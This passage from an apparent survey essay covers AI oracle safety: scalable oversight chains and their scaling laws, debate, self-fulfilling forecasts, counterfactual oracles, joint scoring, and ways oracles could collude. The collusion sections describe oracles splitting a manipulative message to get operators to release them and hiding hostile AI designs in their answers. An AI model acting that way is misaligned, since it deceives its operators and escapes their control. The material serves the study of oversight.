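As an extra test, the entrant suggested running many meta-oracles with no memory and no contact with each other, and discarding any that disagreed with a large majority. The truth should be the easiest answer for them to agree on, although the entrant admitted that a cue in the code under review could help them coordinate a lie. Elsewhere in the thread, someone objected that there is no obvious way to reward an oracle for correctly judging whether another AI is friendly. The oracle might instead learn to meet whatever standard people used.

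One entry avoids part of this problem by seeking a fault that people can demonstrate. A weaker but better-tested oracle looks for a question that makes a stronger one misbehave. A machine puts the question to the stronger oracle, which has no other connection to the weaker one. The weaker oracle is counterfactual, and it earns +1 if the question causes misbehaviour and −1 if it doesn't. If the weaker oracle runs out of time, the episode ends without a test. Somebody still has to define bad behaviour precisely enough for a machine to recognise it.

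The scoring also affects what silence means. If a question has a probability q of working, the expected reward for asking it is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

If running out of time earns nothing, the oracle scores best by staying silent unless q, the chance that its question exposes a fault, is above one half. It could find a hundred questions that each have a 40% chance of exposing a dangerous fault and report none of them. Cutting the penalty from 1 to 1/9 would make it worth reporting any question with more than a 10% chance. Changing the penalty would not help a weaker oracle report faults it is unable to find.

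Dai's "Bug Finder" entry would give a low-bandwidth oracle a list of places in a program, each paired with possible types of bug. The oracle picks one, experts look there, and the reward depends on how serious a bug they find. This works best for ordinary software, since a flaw in a neural network may not be in any one place.

sandfort suggested vetting individual answers. One counterfactual oracle writes a long answer, and another predicts the score that this answer would get after an erasure, with a single erasure event covering both. If the predicted score is too far below the maximum, people throw the answer away. This would remove answers that are probably inaccurate, though an accurate answer can still be dangerous.

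### Trusting programs instead of their author

Tor Økland Barstad's *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (2022), the first in a series of forum posts, asks what people could safely get from a very capable AI that they don't trust. Barstad suggests having it write narrow programs that people can inspect and test. For example, someone who needs a physics simulation would ask for a program that generates simulations, then compare its output with existing measurements. They could also put the original question to a separate copy of the AI that doesn't know about the program, and check whether the results agree.

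Programs that pass can help people verify more complicated programs. Each round would therefore widen the range of things people can check, until they could perhaps verify the code of an aligned AI. Unlike Armstrong's chain, this plan never requires anyone to trust the AI that writes the programs.

Barstad would also restrict how the AI communicates. When it reviews code, it might highlight a passage or give an input that causes an error, but not write an explanation. An imaginary friend in the post's dialogue objects that an input can itself be text, and that highlighting directs people's attention, which is how magicians fool an audience. Barstad's answer is to have other AIs, and people where possible, write the same parts of the program independently, and to track how each suggestion changes the result. Barstad thought a faithful version of the plan could keep the total risk well below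 50%, but admitted that the argument was not conclusive.

A commenter replied that the AI could attack whoever or whatever did the checking. A person might read something harmful or miss what some code does, and a checking program might have a flaw that only the AI can find. The commenter also doubted that formal proofs would help much, because people first have to specify what the AI should prove. If the specification for a power-station controller omits cooling, the AI can honestly prove that a dangerous controller meets it.

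### The chance that the whole chain holds

At every link in a chain like Armstrong's, the overseer has to detect failures in a system more capable than itself. If pⱼ is the probability that link j holds when all the earlier ones have held, the probability that a chain of k links holds is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

A chain of ten links that each hold 95% of the time has a 60% chance of holding. If each link holds 99% of the time, the chance rises to 90%. For the whole chain to hold 99% of the time, each link must hold about 99.9% of the time. A shorter chain has fewer links that can fail, but each overseer in it faces a system further beyond its own abilities.

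To estimate this trade-off, Engels, Baek and colleagues had language models play four games between an overseer and an adversary (*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, 2025). They measured general capability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to winning ten games for every one lost. They also gave each model two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as adversary.

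In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument and decides which of two models is right. In Backdoor Code, an adversary alters a program so that it passes its usual tests but fails on one chosen input, and the overseer looks for signs of tampering. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape from a monitor over five simulated months, and another model decides what happens.

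The researchers then calculated how likely a chain would be to succeed if its final adversary were 400 points above its first overseer. These figures assume the best number of links for each game:

| Game | Who improves as general capability rises | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides, but overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges, but hardly the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides, but adversaries faster | 10.0% |
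| Wargames | Monitors, but hardly the escaping AI | 9.4% |

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a forum summary of the work, puts the chance of success close to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, except in debate, where the paper has it levelling off near 50%. A debate judge who tosses a coin is also right half the time, whereas an overseer who acts at random in the other games almost never wins, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

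In Backdoor Code, adversaries with higher general ratings won more often because they produced more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect. The result might change if models also became better at hiding faults.

### How many links to use

Engels and colleagues give a simple formula for the case where one extra point of general rating adds one point to a model's rating on either side of a game. Let G be the general gap between the first overseer and the final adversary, n the number of equal steps, and A the lead that an overseer has in the game over an equally capable adversary. Then

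P(n) = (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))⁻ⁿ

With a gap of 800 points and a lead of 400, the results are:

| Links | Chance that each link holds | Chance that the whole chain holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |

A chain of four links works best here, though it still fails two times out of three. With fewer links, each overseer faces too strong an adversary, and with more, the small risks at each link add up.

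If overseers have no lead (A = 0), extra links make the chain less likely to hold. A single link across 800 points holds 0.99% of the time, while two links across the same gap both hold 0.83% of the time. When the game strongly favours overseers, the best number of links approaches G × ln(10)/400, or about one for every 174 points.

For Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of links rises with the gap. For Backdoor Code, two links are best in a middle range of gaps, but a single link is better for larger gaps because adversaries gain more than overseers from each increase in general capability.

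These are projections, since the researchers measured only single links, not a whole chain. Their models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 points, a spread of 274, so the calculation for a 400-point gap extrapolates beyond their data. They also note that links may depend on one another, which could make errors compound or partly cancel. The adversaries were models instructed to deceive, which may not resemble a model that has learned to deceive in training.

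The calculation assumes that when an overseer wins, its opponent becomes the next trusted overseer, but the games leave out how this happens. An overseer that finds a backdoor has shown that the AI that planted it is untrustworthy. People still need some way to correct that AI or replace it with a better one before the chain can continue.

### Training a stronger model on a weaker one's answers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper from OpenAI, tested whether a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers, mistakes included, and the strong model usually became more accurate than the weaker one. On chess puzzles, though, the benefit of using a larger strong model levelled off as the gap between the two models widened.

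They then inserted two models of intermediate size, so that the weakest model taught the first, the first taught the second, and the second taught the largest. With this bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising as the final student got larger. The researchers considered bootstrapping plausible for some tasks, but concluded that it would not be enough on its own to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

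*Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) removed the weak teacher. It gave models the set of possible labels and examples with random or invalid labels, then improved their answers over several rounds. In a test on two larger models, this worked about as well as giving them a few correctly labelled examples. The result is encouraging for bringing out knowledge a model already has, but less so for vetting, because a student can surpass a poor teacher without the teacher being able to tell when the student is wrong.

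### Letting two AIs argue

Debate is meant to let a judge oversee AIs much more capable than the judge. Each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge can focus on the point where they disagree.

Suppose one AI drafts a contract with 2,000 clauses and claims that all of them are sound. Its opponent says that clause 1,347 lets the supplier raise prices without notice. The judge reads that clause and whatever it refers to, and decides who is right. If the opponent is good at finding mistakes, the judge doesn't need to read the other clauses.

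Debate could allow longer steps in a chain of trust, but the guarantee in the original 2018 proposal allowed the honest debater unlimited computation, so winning might require searching through every possible solution. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives rules under which the honest side needs little more computation than solving the problem alone would take. If the solution takes T steps, the honest side's work grows at most in proportion to T log T. The number of human judgements stays the same however large T becomes, and the guarantee holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

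The rules also cover judgements that vary, as when two lawyers read the same clause differently. But the rules require that the AIs can write out their reasoning in steps that people could check given enough time. An AI that reaches the right answer by intuition may have no such steps to show.

A dishonest debater can also hide an error where neither side can find it. For example, an AI claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. In fact the number is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each, so just one of these million claims is false. The opponent can tell from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but it would have to factor the number to find the false claim. If it picks a range at random, it will almost certainly pick a true claim and lose the debate.

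Here the judge could run the quick test too. The same trick is more dangerous when no such test exists, as in an argument about the safety of a new AI. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the opponent's task. One AI, the prover, still splits the problem into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover may then pick a claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low.

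If an argument rests on ten claims and one is false, an estimator that can't tell which gives each a 90% chance of being true. Together these estimates imply that about one claim is false, so the argument is unsafe to accept. The prover could show that a particular estimate is badly wrong only if it knew which claim was false, and it doesn't know either, so obfuscation no longer gives it an advantage. The guarantee requires stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities must not change the conclusion. An honest prover may have trouble finding a stable argument if the conclusion depends on one delicate step.

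No version of debate works if the two AIs cooperate to deceive the judge. Engels and colleagues tested a much simpler form of debate, so their result near 50% doesn't measure how well these newer rules would work.

### People at the bottom of the chain

In most of these plans, the first overseer is human. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied how well people oversee AI in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). They began with data from a 2022 experiment in which people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model could alone. This had looked like evidence that people could oversee a more knowledgeable AI.

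On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues think many participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. This raises the combined score, but people who do it won't catch the model's mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves.

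In a new experiment with 192 people, a GPT-3.5 model scored 75% alone, while people who could talk to it scored 69%. Another group also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers, a very short form of debate. They scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's 75%.

The main experiment gave people more time and better resources. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers and could do research online. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up, but they did no better overall. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

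Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods, and they say their results reveal little about stronger ones such as debate over several rounds. But the experiments show why accuracy is a poor measure of how well one step in a chain checks another. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time will also score 75%, without detecting any of its errors.

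## Predictions that change what they predict

Anyone who checks an oracle's forecasts against later events assumes that the forecasts left those events alone. But in Armstrong and O'Rorke's company experiment, publishing a prediction of p changes a company's profit from u to

0.7u + 0.6p

Take a company that would earn 6. The oracle predicts 6, investors and customers read this, and the company earns 7.8. A counterfactual oracle would go on predicting 6. But its operators might want forecasts that match the profits people actually see, and so fit each new prediction to the last published result. Armstrong and O'Rorke didn't try this, but their formula shows what would happen if nothing else changed:

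| Round | Prediction | Profit once people have read it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 8.88 | 9.53 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 9.53 | 9.92 | 0.39 |

The profits approach 10.5, and a prediction of 10.5 comes true because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A prediction that comes true after people read it is called a fixed point. At this fixed point the oracle makes no errors, but the company earns 75% more than it would have without the oracle, and nobody could discover that from the oracle's record.

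### When the loop settles

Each round in the table multiplies the distance to the fixed point by 0.6, from 4.5 to 2.7 to 1.62. The factor 0.6 is the slope of the response, or how much the outcome moves when the prediction moves by one. The loop settles if the slope is between −1 and 1. If the public reacted twice as strongly, the slope would be 1.2, and predictions that started at 6 would go to 11.4, 17.9 and 25.7, and keep growing. When the response is a curve, its slope at a fixed point determines whether nearby predictions move towards that point or away from it.

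A negative slope means that people react against the forecast. Suppose 900 people would visit a beach if they expected it to be empty, and each predicted visitor keeps one real visitor away. A forecast of 900 keeps everyone away, and the next forecast of 0 brings 900 people. The forecasts alternate between 900 and 0 forever and never reach the fixed point of 450. If the forecaster instead predicts the average of all the crowds so far, the third forecast is 450 and comes true. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) found a similar benefit in a more general setting, where retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges on a wider range of problems, and often faster.

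Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences its own target. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a customer to default, charges a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely. They studied what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data that its previous version helped to create. Their main theorem uses three quantities:

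- ε, the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- γ, the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change.
- β, the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. In the company example, the loss is squared error, so γ and β are equal. Since ε is 0.6, the theorem gives a factor of 0.6, the same as in the table. It guarantees a prediction within 0.1 of the fixed point after ten rounds, and the actual sequence comes that close in eight.

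Weak influence alone doesn't guarantee convergence. Suppose a model has one parameter θ between −1 and 1, its loss is yθ, and y is always 0.01 times the deployed θ. Retraining minimizes the loss with y held fixed. If y starts out positive, the best choice is −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so the best choice becomes 1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever. For fixed y, the loss is a straight line in θ, so it lacks the upward curve that the theorem requires. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives no guarantee for repeated retraining if any of the three conditions fails.

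Sometimes no fixed point exists. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. Every prediction from 0 to 1 is then wrong.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can reliably converge to a single stable point that is the worst possible one. Suppose a café that opens for h hours a week gets 0.6h customers an hour, because people come more often if they can count on finding it open. Its weekly profit is h times the number of customers an hour, minus costs of h²/2. At 50 hours, it gets 30 customers an hour and makes 250. The owner calculates that 30 hours would be the most profitable choice if 30 customers an hour kept coming, and cuts back. Then only 18 customers an hour come, so the owner cuts back to 18 hours. Profits fall from 250 to 90 to 32, and the café heads towards closing, although every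 decision was the best response to the latest figures.

### Four oracles in one simulation

In 2019 Armstrong simulated several oracles facing the same self-confirming problem. At each step, the oracle names a number from −5 to 5. The outcome depends on that number and on random noise, and the oracle's loss is its squared error. There are two honest fixed points, −2 and 4. At −2 the noise has a standard deviation of only 1, but the slope is 2, so repeated prediction moves away from that point. At 4 the noise is four times as large, but the slope is about −0.83, so repeated prediction moves toward it. Armstrong also included a cheating answer, 2.5, which has no error because it represents an output that tricks people or hacks the scoring.

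He ran the naive and low-bandwidth oracles 1,000 times each, for 10,000 steps per run:

| Oracle | How it chooses an answer | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Averages every outcome so far | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest |
| Low-bandwidth | Tries the 11 whole numbers, then keeps the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in the rest |
| High-bandwidth | Does the same with 101 numbers, 0.1 apart | 2.5, the cheating answer |
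| Counterfactual | Averages only the outcomes of erased steps | 1 |

The naive oracle ignores its own influence and does badly. Its average loss is 16 at the fixed point and 9 at −5, where it would have kept falling if the range had been wider. Both losses are higher than its average early in the runs, so it became less accurate with experience.

The low-bandwidth oracle does much better, with an average loss of 1, but it avoids cheating only because 2.5 is not a whole number. It is also as likely to choose −3 as the honest −2, because both answers have the same average loss. An answer of −3 always produces an outcome of −4, so it is always wrong by exactly one, while −2 is right on average with a typical error of one.

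In a tenth of the counterfactual oracle's steps, an erasure replaces its answer with 0 before the answer can affect anything. The outcome in those steps averages 1, so the oracle learns to predict 1. When that answer isn't erased, the outcome averages 2. The oracle never finds the cheating answer, because cheating has no effect in the steps the oracle learns from.

### Why the highest score may go to a false forecast

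The best answer in that simulation, apart from cheating, was −2.5. It makes the outcome exactly −3, so its loss is only 0.25, even though it isn't a fixed point. A proper scoring rule is guaranteed to reward honesty only if the forecast can't affect the outcome.

Suppose drivers fill their tanks early when they expect a petrol shortage, so that the chance of one is 15% plus half the probability the oracle announces. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 30%, and its expected squared error is 0.21. If the oracle announces 0%, the true chance is 15% and the expected squared error falls to 0.15. The false forecast scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

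In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast is dishonest in some situations. This holds even when a change in the forecast shifts the actual probabilities by a smaller amount and there is only one fixed point. They also show that if the response to the forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero.

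The damage can be much worse than a missed petrol shortage. One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. An AI that keeps refitting its forecast to readers' reactions will end up at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. An AI that minimises its expected squared error will instead announce that a run is certain, which makes the true probability 94.6%. Its expected squared error is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of either 10% or 90%.

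Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how dishonest the forecast can be. With two outcomes and squared error, the announced probability can be wrong by at most half the slope, which would be 25 percentage points in the petrol example. In 948 random simulations with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.10. For two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the error as small as people like, but no rule can do this for three or more. The stakes under such a two-outcome rule vary enormously, so a mistake near one probability might cost millions of dollars and the same mistake near another only a few cents. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the two-outcome case and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

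An AI might not pursue the highest score in this way, though. Retraining selects the best forecast for outcomes that have already happened, so it doesn't reward forecasts for influencing outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that retraining and several similar methods lead to fixed points, and they think such an AI could be safer because it doesn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal. In the bank example, the result would then depend on whether the first forecast was above 60%.

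Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give another reason for optimism. On past data, an oracle that honestly reports its probabilities does exactly as well as one that looks for the highest-scoring report, and honesty is simpler because it needs no extra calculation. But because both do equally well, developers can't tell from past data which kind they have trained.

### Asking again after an erasure

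A counterfactual oracle avoids these problems as long as its operators obey the rule against asking a second oracle after an erasure. They will be tempted to break the rule because the erasure leaves them without the answer they wanted.

If E₁ and E₂ are the events that the first and second oracles' answers are erased, the operators want to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F when both answers are erased. But if they ask again after the first answer is erased, the first oracle does best by reporting E(F | E₁), which mostly reflects cases where people read the second answer.

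The company from the start of this section shows the difference. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of erasure. The second oracle is the last one, so it predicts 6. If the first answer is hidden, people read the second 99% of the time and the company earns 7.8. The first oracle's best prediction is therefore

0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 7.8 = 7.78

If the operators would ask a third oracle after a second erasure, the first oracle's best prediction rises to 8.86. Each further oracle in reserve moves the prediction closer to 10.5, much as it did when the operators fitted each forecast to published results. Even if the operators ask only one question this time, their plan to ask again changes the answer, provided the oracle can anticipate that plan or has learned from episodes in which they asked again.

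Asking again doesn't always do harm. Suppose a student will pass an exam unless she reads that she will fail. The last oracle predicts that she will pass, and she reads this and passes, so every earlier oracle also predicts a pass. But if people promise to keep asking until they get an answer, no oracle is last. Each oracle could then correctly predict that she will fail, because the next one will tell her so.

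People can also repeat a question without meaning to. Rubi and Johannes point out that operators are likely to rephrase a question or split it into parts, and that the answers to different questions may be logically connected. Suppose the company pays a quarter of its profits in tax. An erasure hides the profit forecast of 6, but in the same week the public reads a forecast that the company will pay 1.5 in tax. Investors work out the profit forecast from this and react, and the company earns 7.8. The automated scorer records 7.8 as the result of an episode in which nobody saw the prediction. The oracle trains on that figure, and its later forecasts drift towards the fixed point.

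### Oracles that predict one another

Even careful operators can't control what other people ask. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about the price of semiconductors. OpenAI's oracle predicts the price in a world where people read DeepMind's answer but not OpenAI's, and DeepMind's oracle does the reverse. The two predictions are consistent only if each is correct in a world where people read the other.

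If the two firms ask about the company's profit instead, and the public reacts to either forecast in the same way, the oracles' predictions a and b must satisfy

a = 4.2 + 0.6b and b = 4.2 + 0.6a

The only solution is 10.5 for both. Each oracle is counterfactual, but together they give the same answer as a single oracle whose forecasts everyone reads. If they were predicting the bank run, they could agree on 10%, 60% or 90%, and neither design would determine which.

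It doesn't help to have each oracle imagine that it doesn't exist. With five such oracles, each would predict a world that contains the other four, each of those would predict a world with three, and so on. For the company, that gives a prediction of 9.92, most of the way from 6 to 10.5. Even a single oracle of this kind could have this problem. Being asked the question is evidence that people badly want an oracle's answer, so it may predict that they would build another oracle if it didn't exist.

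Firms that retrain ordinary predictive models also influence each other. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) work out when retraining by such a group converges. Their reflexivity matrix records how strongly each model can shift the best choice for itself and for every other model. The matrix's spectral radius is roughly the factor by which each round of retraining multiplies a disturbance in the long run. If the radius is below 1, retraining always converges to a single equilibrium. If it is above 1, in some cases losses keep accumulating for a long time, whatever method each firm uses to learn from its own data.

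Suppose each unit of change in a firm's forecast moves its own outcome by 0.6 and another firm's by 0.3, and the other firm's forecast has the same effects in return. The spectral radius is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and the forecasts settle. If the influence on the other firm rises to 0.5, the radius is 1.1 and the forecasts move steadily further from equilibrium. Either firm's forecasts would still settle on their own, so neither firm could discover the problem by testing its model in isolation.

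*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a weaker kind of stability is much easier to reach. It requires only that learners have low regret, meaning that over time they do almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. A random mixture of the models the learners have used becomes stable, but individual forecasts may still fluctuate.

### Hiding or replacing every answer

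The simplest fix for repeated questions is to use one erasure for all of them. If a single random draw determines whether to hide the answer, every rephrasing of it and every related forecast, then E₁ and E₂ are the same event and the oracle predicts 6 again. The operators must recognise which questions are related and accept that if the draw hides the answers, they will learn nothing about the subject until the episode ends.

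Two firms could do this by using a public random number to decide when both hide their answers. If each firm erased its answers separately with a 1% chance, both erasures would coincide only once in 10,000 rounds, whereas a shared draw can hide both answers once in 100. But each firm would have to trust the other to keep its forecasts hidden, and any third firm with an oracle would also have to join.

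A commenter on Rubi and Johannes's post proposed going further and having each oracle assume that nobody can ever read any oracle's answer. People in that world would have no reason to build a replacement, since its answers would be unreadable too. Another commenter replied that if people couldn't get an answer from one oracle, they would build one that worked. Ruling that out would take something like a law of nature, and developers can't train an oracle on episodes in which such a law holds. Rubi and Johannes have the same difficulty with their own preferred world, where oracles can't exist, and say that nobody currently knows how to train for it.

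They also suggest having the oracle predict a world in which a much simpler oracle has replaced it. People in that world still get a forecast, so they have less reason to look for another, and the forecast they get doesn't depend on what the real oracle says. Armstrong's simulation in effect did this, since every erasure output a 0 in place of the oracle's answer. Developers could train the real oracle this way by publishing the simpler oracle's forecast in a few randomly chosen episodes and scoring the real oracle's hidden forecast against the outcome.

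How useful this is depends on the stand-in. If the stand-in always predicts earnings of 6, the oracle predicts 7.8, and the company earns 8.88 once people have read the oracle's forecast. If the stand-in predicts 10, the oracle predicts 10.2, and the company earns 10.32. The error is always 0.6 times the gap between the stand-in's forecast and the oracle's, so a good stand-in makes the published forecast nearly accurate. But if the operators improve the stand-in by giving it the oracle's latest answer each time, they recreate the loop that led to 10.5.

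### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Another approach is to ask the oracle what would happen after each action people might take in response to its prediction. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of an epidemic in which a government orders social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. Distancing prevents many infections, so no single forecast can be right. But the oracle can correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it, and both predictions stay true whatever the government does.

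This removes the loop but creates a new opportunity for the oracle to lie, because people never see what the rejected action would have done. Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. If the oracle reports both rates accurately, the doctor chooses A, and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.25. If it reports B's rate accurately but claims that A cures only 20%, the doctor chooses B, the expected squared error falls to 0.19, and no one tests the claim about A. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this kind of manipulation in general.

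One proposed fix is to subtract the part of the error that comes from the outcome's own randomness. An honest forecast then has an expected error of zero whether the doctor chooses treatment A or B, so the oracle gains nothing by steering the doctor to the more predictable one. But it also loses nothing by doing so, unless the doctor sometimes tries each treatment. Estimating the randomness requires at least two results for each action, which people can get for a treatment but not for a single bank run.

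Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, makes two oracles compete. Both give a forecast for every action, and each oracle's score is its own accuracy minus the other's:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, o) − s(pⱼ, o)

Here o is the outcome, pᵢ and pⱼ are the two forecasts for the chosen action, and s is an ordinary proper scoring rule. The scores always add up to zero. In the simplest version, the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action and chooses the action that looks best on those forecasts.

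Suppose both oracles predict that treatment A cures only 20% of patients. The doctor chooses B, both are accurate about it, and both score zero. If one oracle instead gives A's true cure rate, the doctor chooses A. The honest oracle's expected squared error is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest one gains 0.09. Overstating a cure rate fails for a similar reason. If both predict that B cures 60%, the doctor chooses B. Either oracle can then gain 0.12 by giving the true figure, because the other's prediction still leads the doctor to choose B. An oracle can't gain by steering the doctor to a more predictable treatment, because its rival benefits equally.

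Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and both oracles are honest about that action. The oracles' forecasts for other actions may still be somewhat wrong. The paper also proves that no other kind of scoring rule can achieve this result without favoring some outcomes or actions over others, so developers are unlikely to get this protection by accident.

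Unlike most of the other repairs, joint scoring still works over a sequence of questions. The decision-maker can narrow a long list of actions by repeatedly halving it, and the oracles still have an incentive to be honest even though each answer affects the next question. However, the options have to be specific. In Hudson's example, a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, so the oracles can still influence what the professor orders, perhaps by predicting a disappointing meal so that the professor picks something cheap.

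Hudson tested the method on small neural networks, with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, using training that deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing the choice. Networks trained without competition became very accurate about the actions they steered the decision-maker towards but less accurate about the rest, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both overall accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Competition also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. When the two competing forecasts differed slightly, it did so faster than removing the reward for influence.

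The theory assumes that both oracles know the same things. Two copies of one model nearly meet this assumption, but rival firms' models may not. Joint scoring also needs a decision-maker who chooses from a list, so it doesn't suit a public profit forecast, where thousands of investors each react in their own way.

Even honest forecasts can mislead if they group outcomes badly. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) describe someone deciding whether to replace an old software system. The new system is less likely to fail (25% against 30%), but most of its failures would be major and most of the old one's minor, so anyone who knew this would keep the old system. In their method, one AI proposes a list of outcomes and another splits them further. If the split changes the decision, the second AI gains and the first loses, so the first does best by giving the shortest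 list for which no further detail could change the decision. They have used this method to have language models pick a small set of tests that lets a weaker model judge which of two programs is better. Like Hudson's earlier result, their proof assumes that the two AIs have the same beliefs.

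## Answers that are harmless singly and dangerous together

Joint scoring keeps two oracles honest because each gains exactly what the other loses. Most schemes with several oracles don't score them this way. If all the oracles would gain from the same harmful outcome, they have a reason to work towards it together. People who check the answers one at a time may not notice.

### Two halves of a message

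Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example of such collusion. The operators of a low-bandwidth oracle are confident that any five-bit message is safe, so their list L has 2⁵ = 32 entries. But their question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes ten bits. They are tempted to ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five.

Checking each of the 32 answers in L on its own doesn't check the 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs that two oracles could produce. Suppose L lists cleaning products, and each oracle names one to use on a dirty floor. If one names bleach and the other ammonia, the mixture gives off toxic gas. People could check 1,024 pairs in a day or two, but four oracles can produce more than a million combinations. It is also much harder to tell whether a message will manipulate its reader than whether two chemicals react.

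If people can't grade one oracle's answer until they also have the other's, each oracle can supply half of a message that persuades them to release both oracles. The oracles then collect more reward than honest answers would earn. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking the first oracle's half, rewarding that oracle and shutting it down before starting the second. By the time anyone puts the halves together, nothing can add to the first oracle's reward, so it has no reason to contribute to a dangerous message.

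The second oracle might still receive the first half of a dangerous pair by chance. If exactly one of the 1,024 pairs is dangerous and all honest answers are equally likely, this happens one time in 32, and the second oracle can then complete the pair. However, once people know the first half, only 32 messages are possible. They can check those and remove any dangerous ending from the second oracle's list.

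Separate scoring also requires a question that divides into parts with their own right answers. To find the best of 1,024 companies, investors could sort them into 32 industries of 32 companies, ask which industry will do best this week, wait for the result, and then ask which company in that industry will do best next week. This takes two weeks, and it misses the best company if the rest of its industry does badly.

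### Cooperation without communication

Armstrong argued that two counterfactual oracles could collude even if they can't communicate. Each could hide the design of a hostile AI in its answer, perhaps in the last digits of a number, and that AI would give the other oracle the highest possible reward. If each oracle has its own erasure event, people will usually still read the second oracle's answer when the first's is erased. If they then build the AI it describes, that AI can reward the first oracle.

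Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of erasure, an honest answer scores 0.90 out of 1, and hiding a design lowers that score by 0.01. Suppose also that people build the hostile AI whenever they read an answer that contains its design. After an erasure of its own answer, the first oracle's expected score is:

| | Second oracle hides a design | Second oracle is honest |
|---|---|---|
| First oracle hides a design | 0.9989 | 0.8900 |
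| First oracle is honest | 0.9990 | 0.9000 |

Both oracles score more if both hide designs than if both are honest. But whatever the second oracle does, the first scores slightly more by being honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes will be honest. An oracle will hide a design only if it reasons that a similar oracle in the same position will make the same choice, so that the only possible scores are 0.9989 if both hide designs and 0.90 if both are honest. Forum authors call this kind of bargain acausal trade, because neither oracle's choice affects the other's.

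In the discussion that followed, someone pointed out that the hostile AI could reward only oracles that had joined in. The first oracle's score for being honest while the second hides a design would then fall from 0.9990 to about 0.90. Ordinary causal reasoning would be enough to sustain the collusion, because each oracle does better by hiding a design if it expects the other to. But honesty is also stable, because an oracle that expects the other to be honest still has no reason to hide a design.

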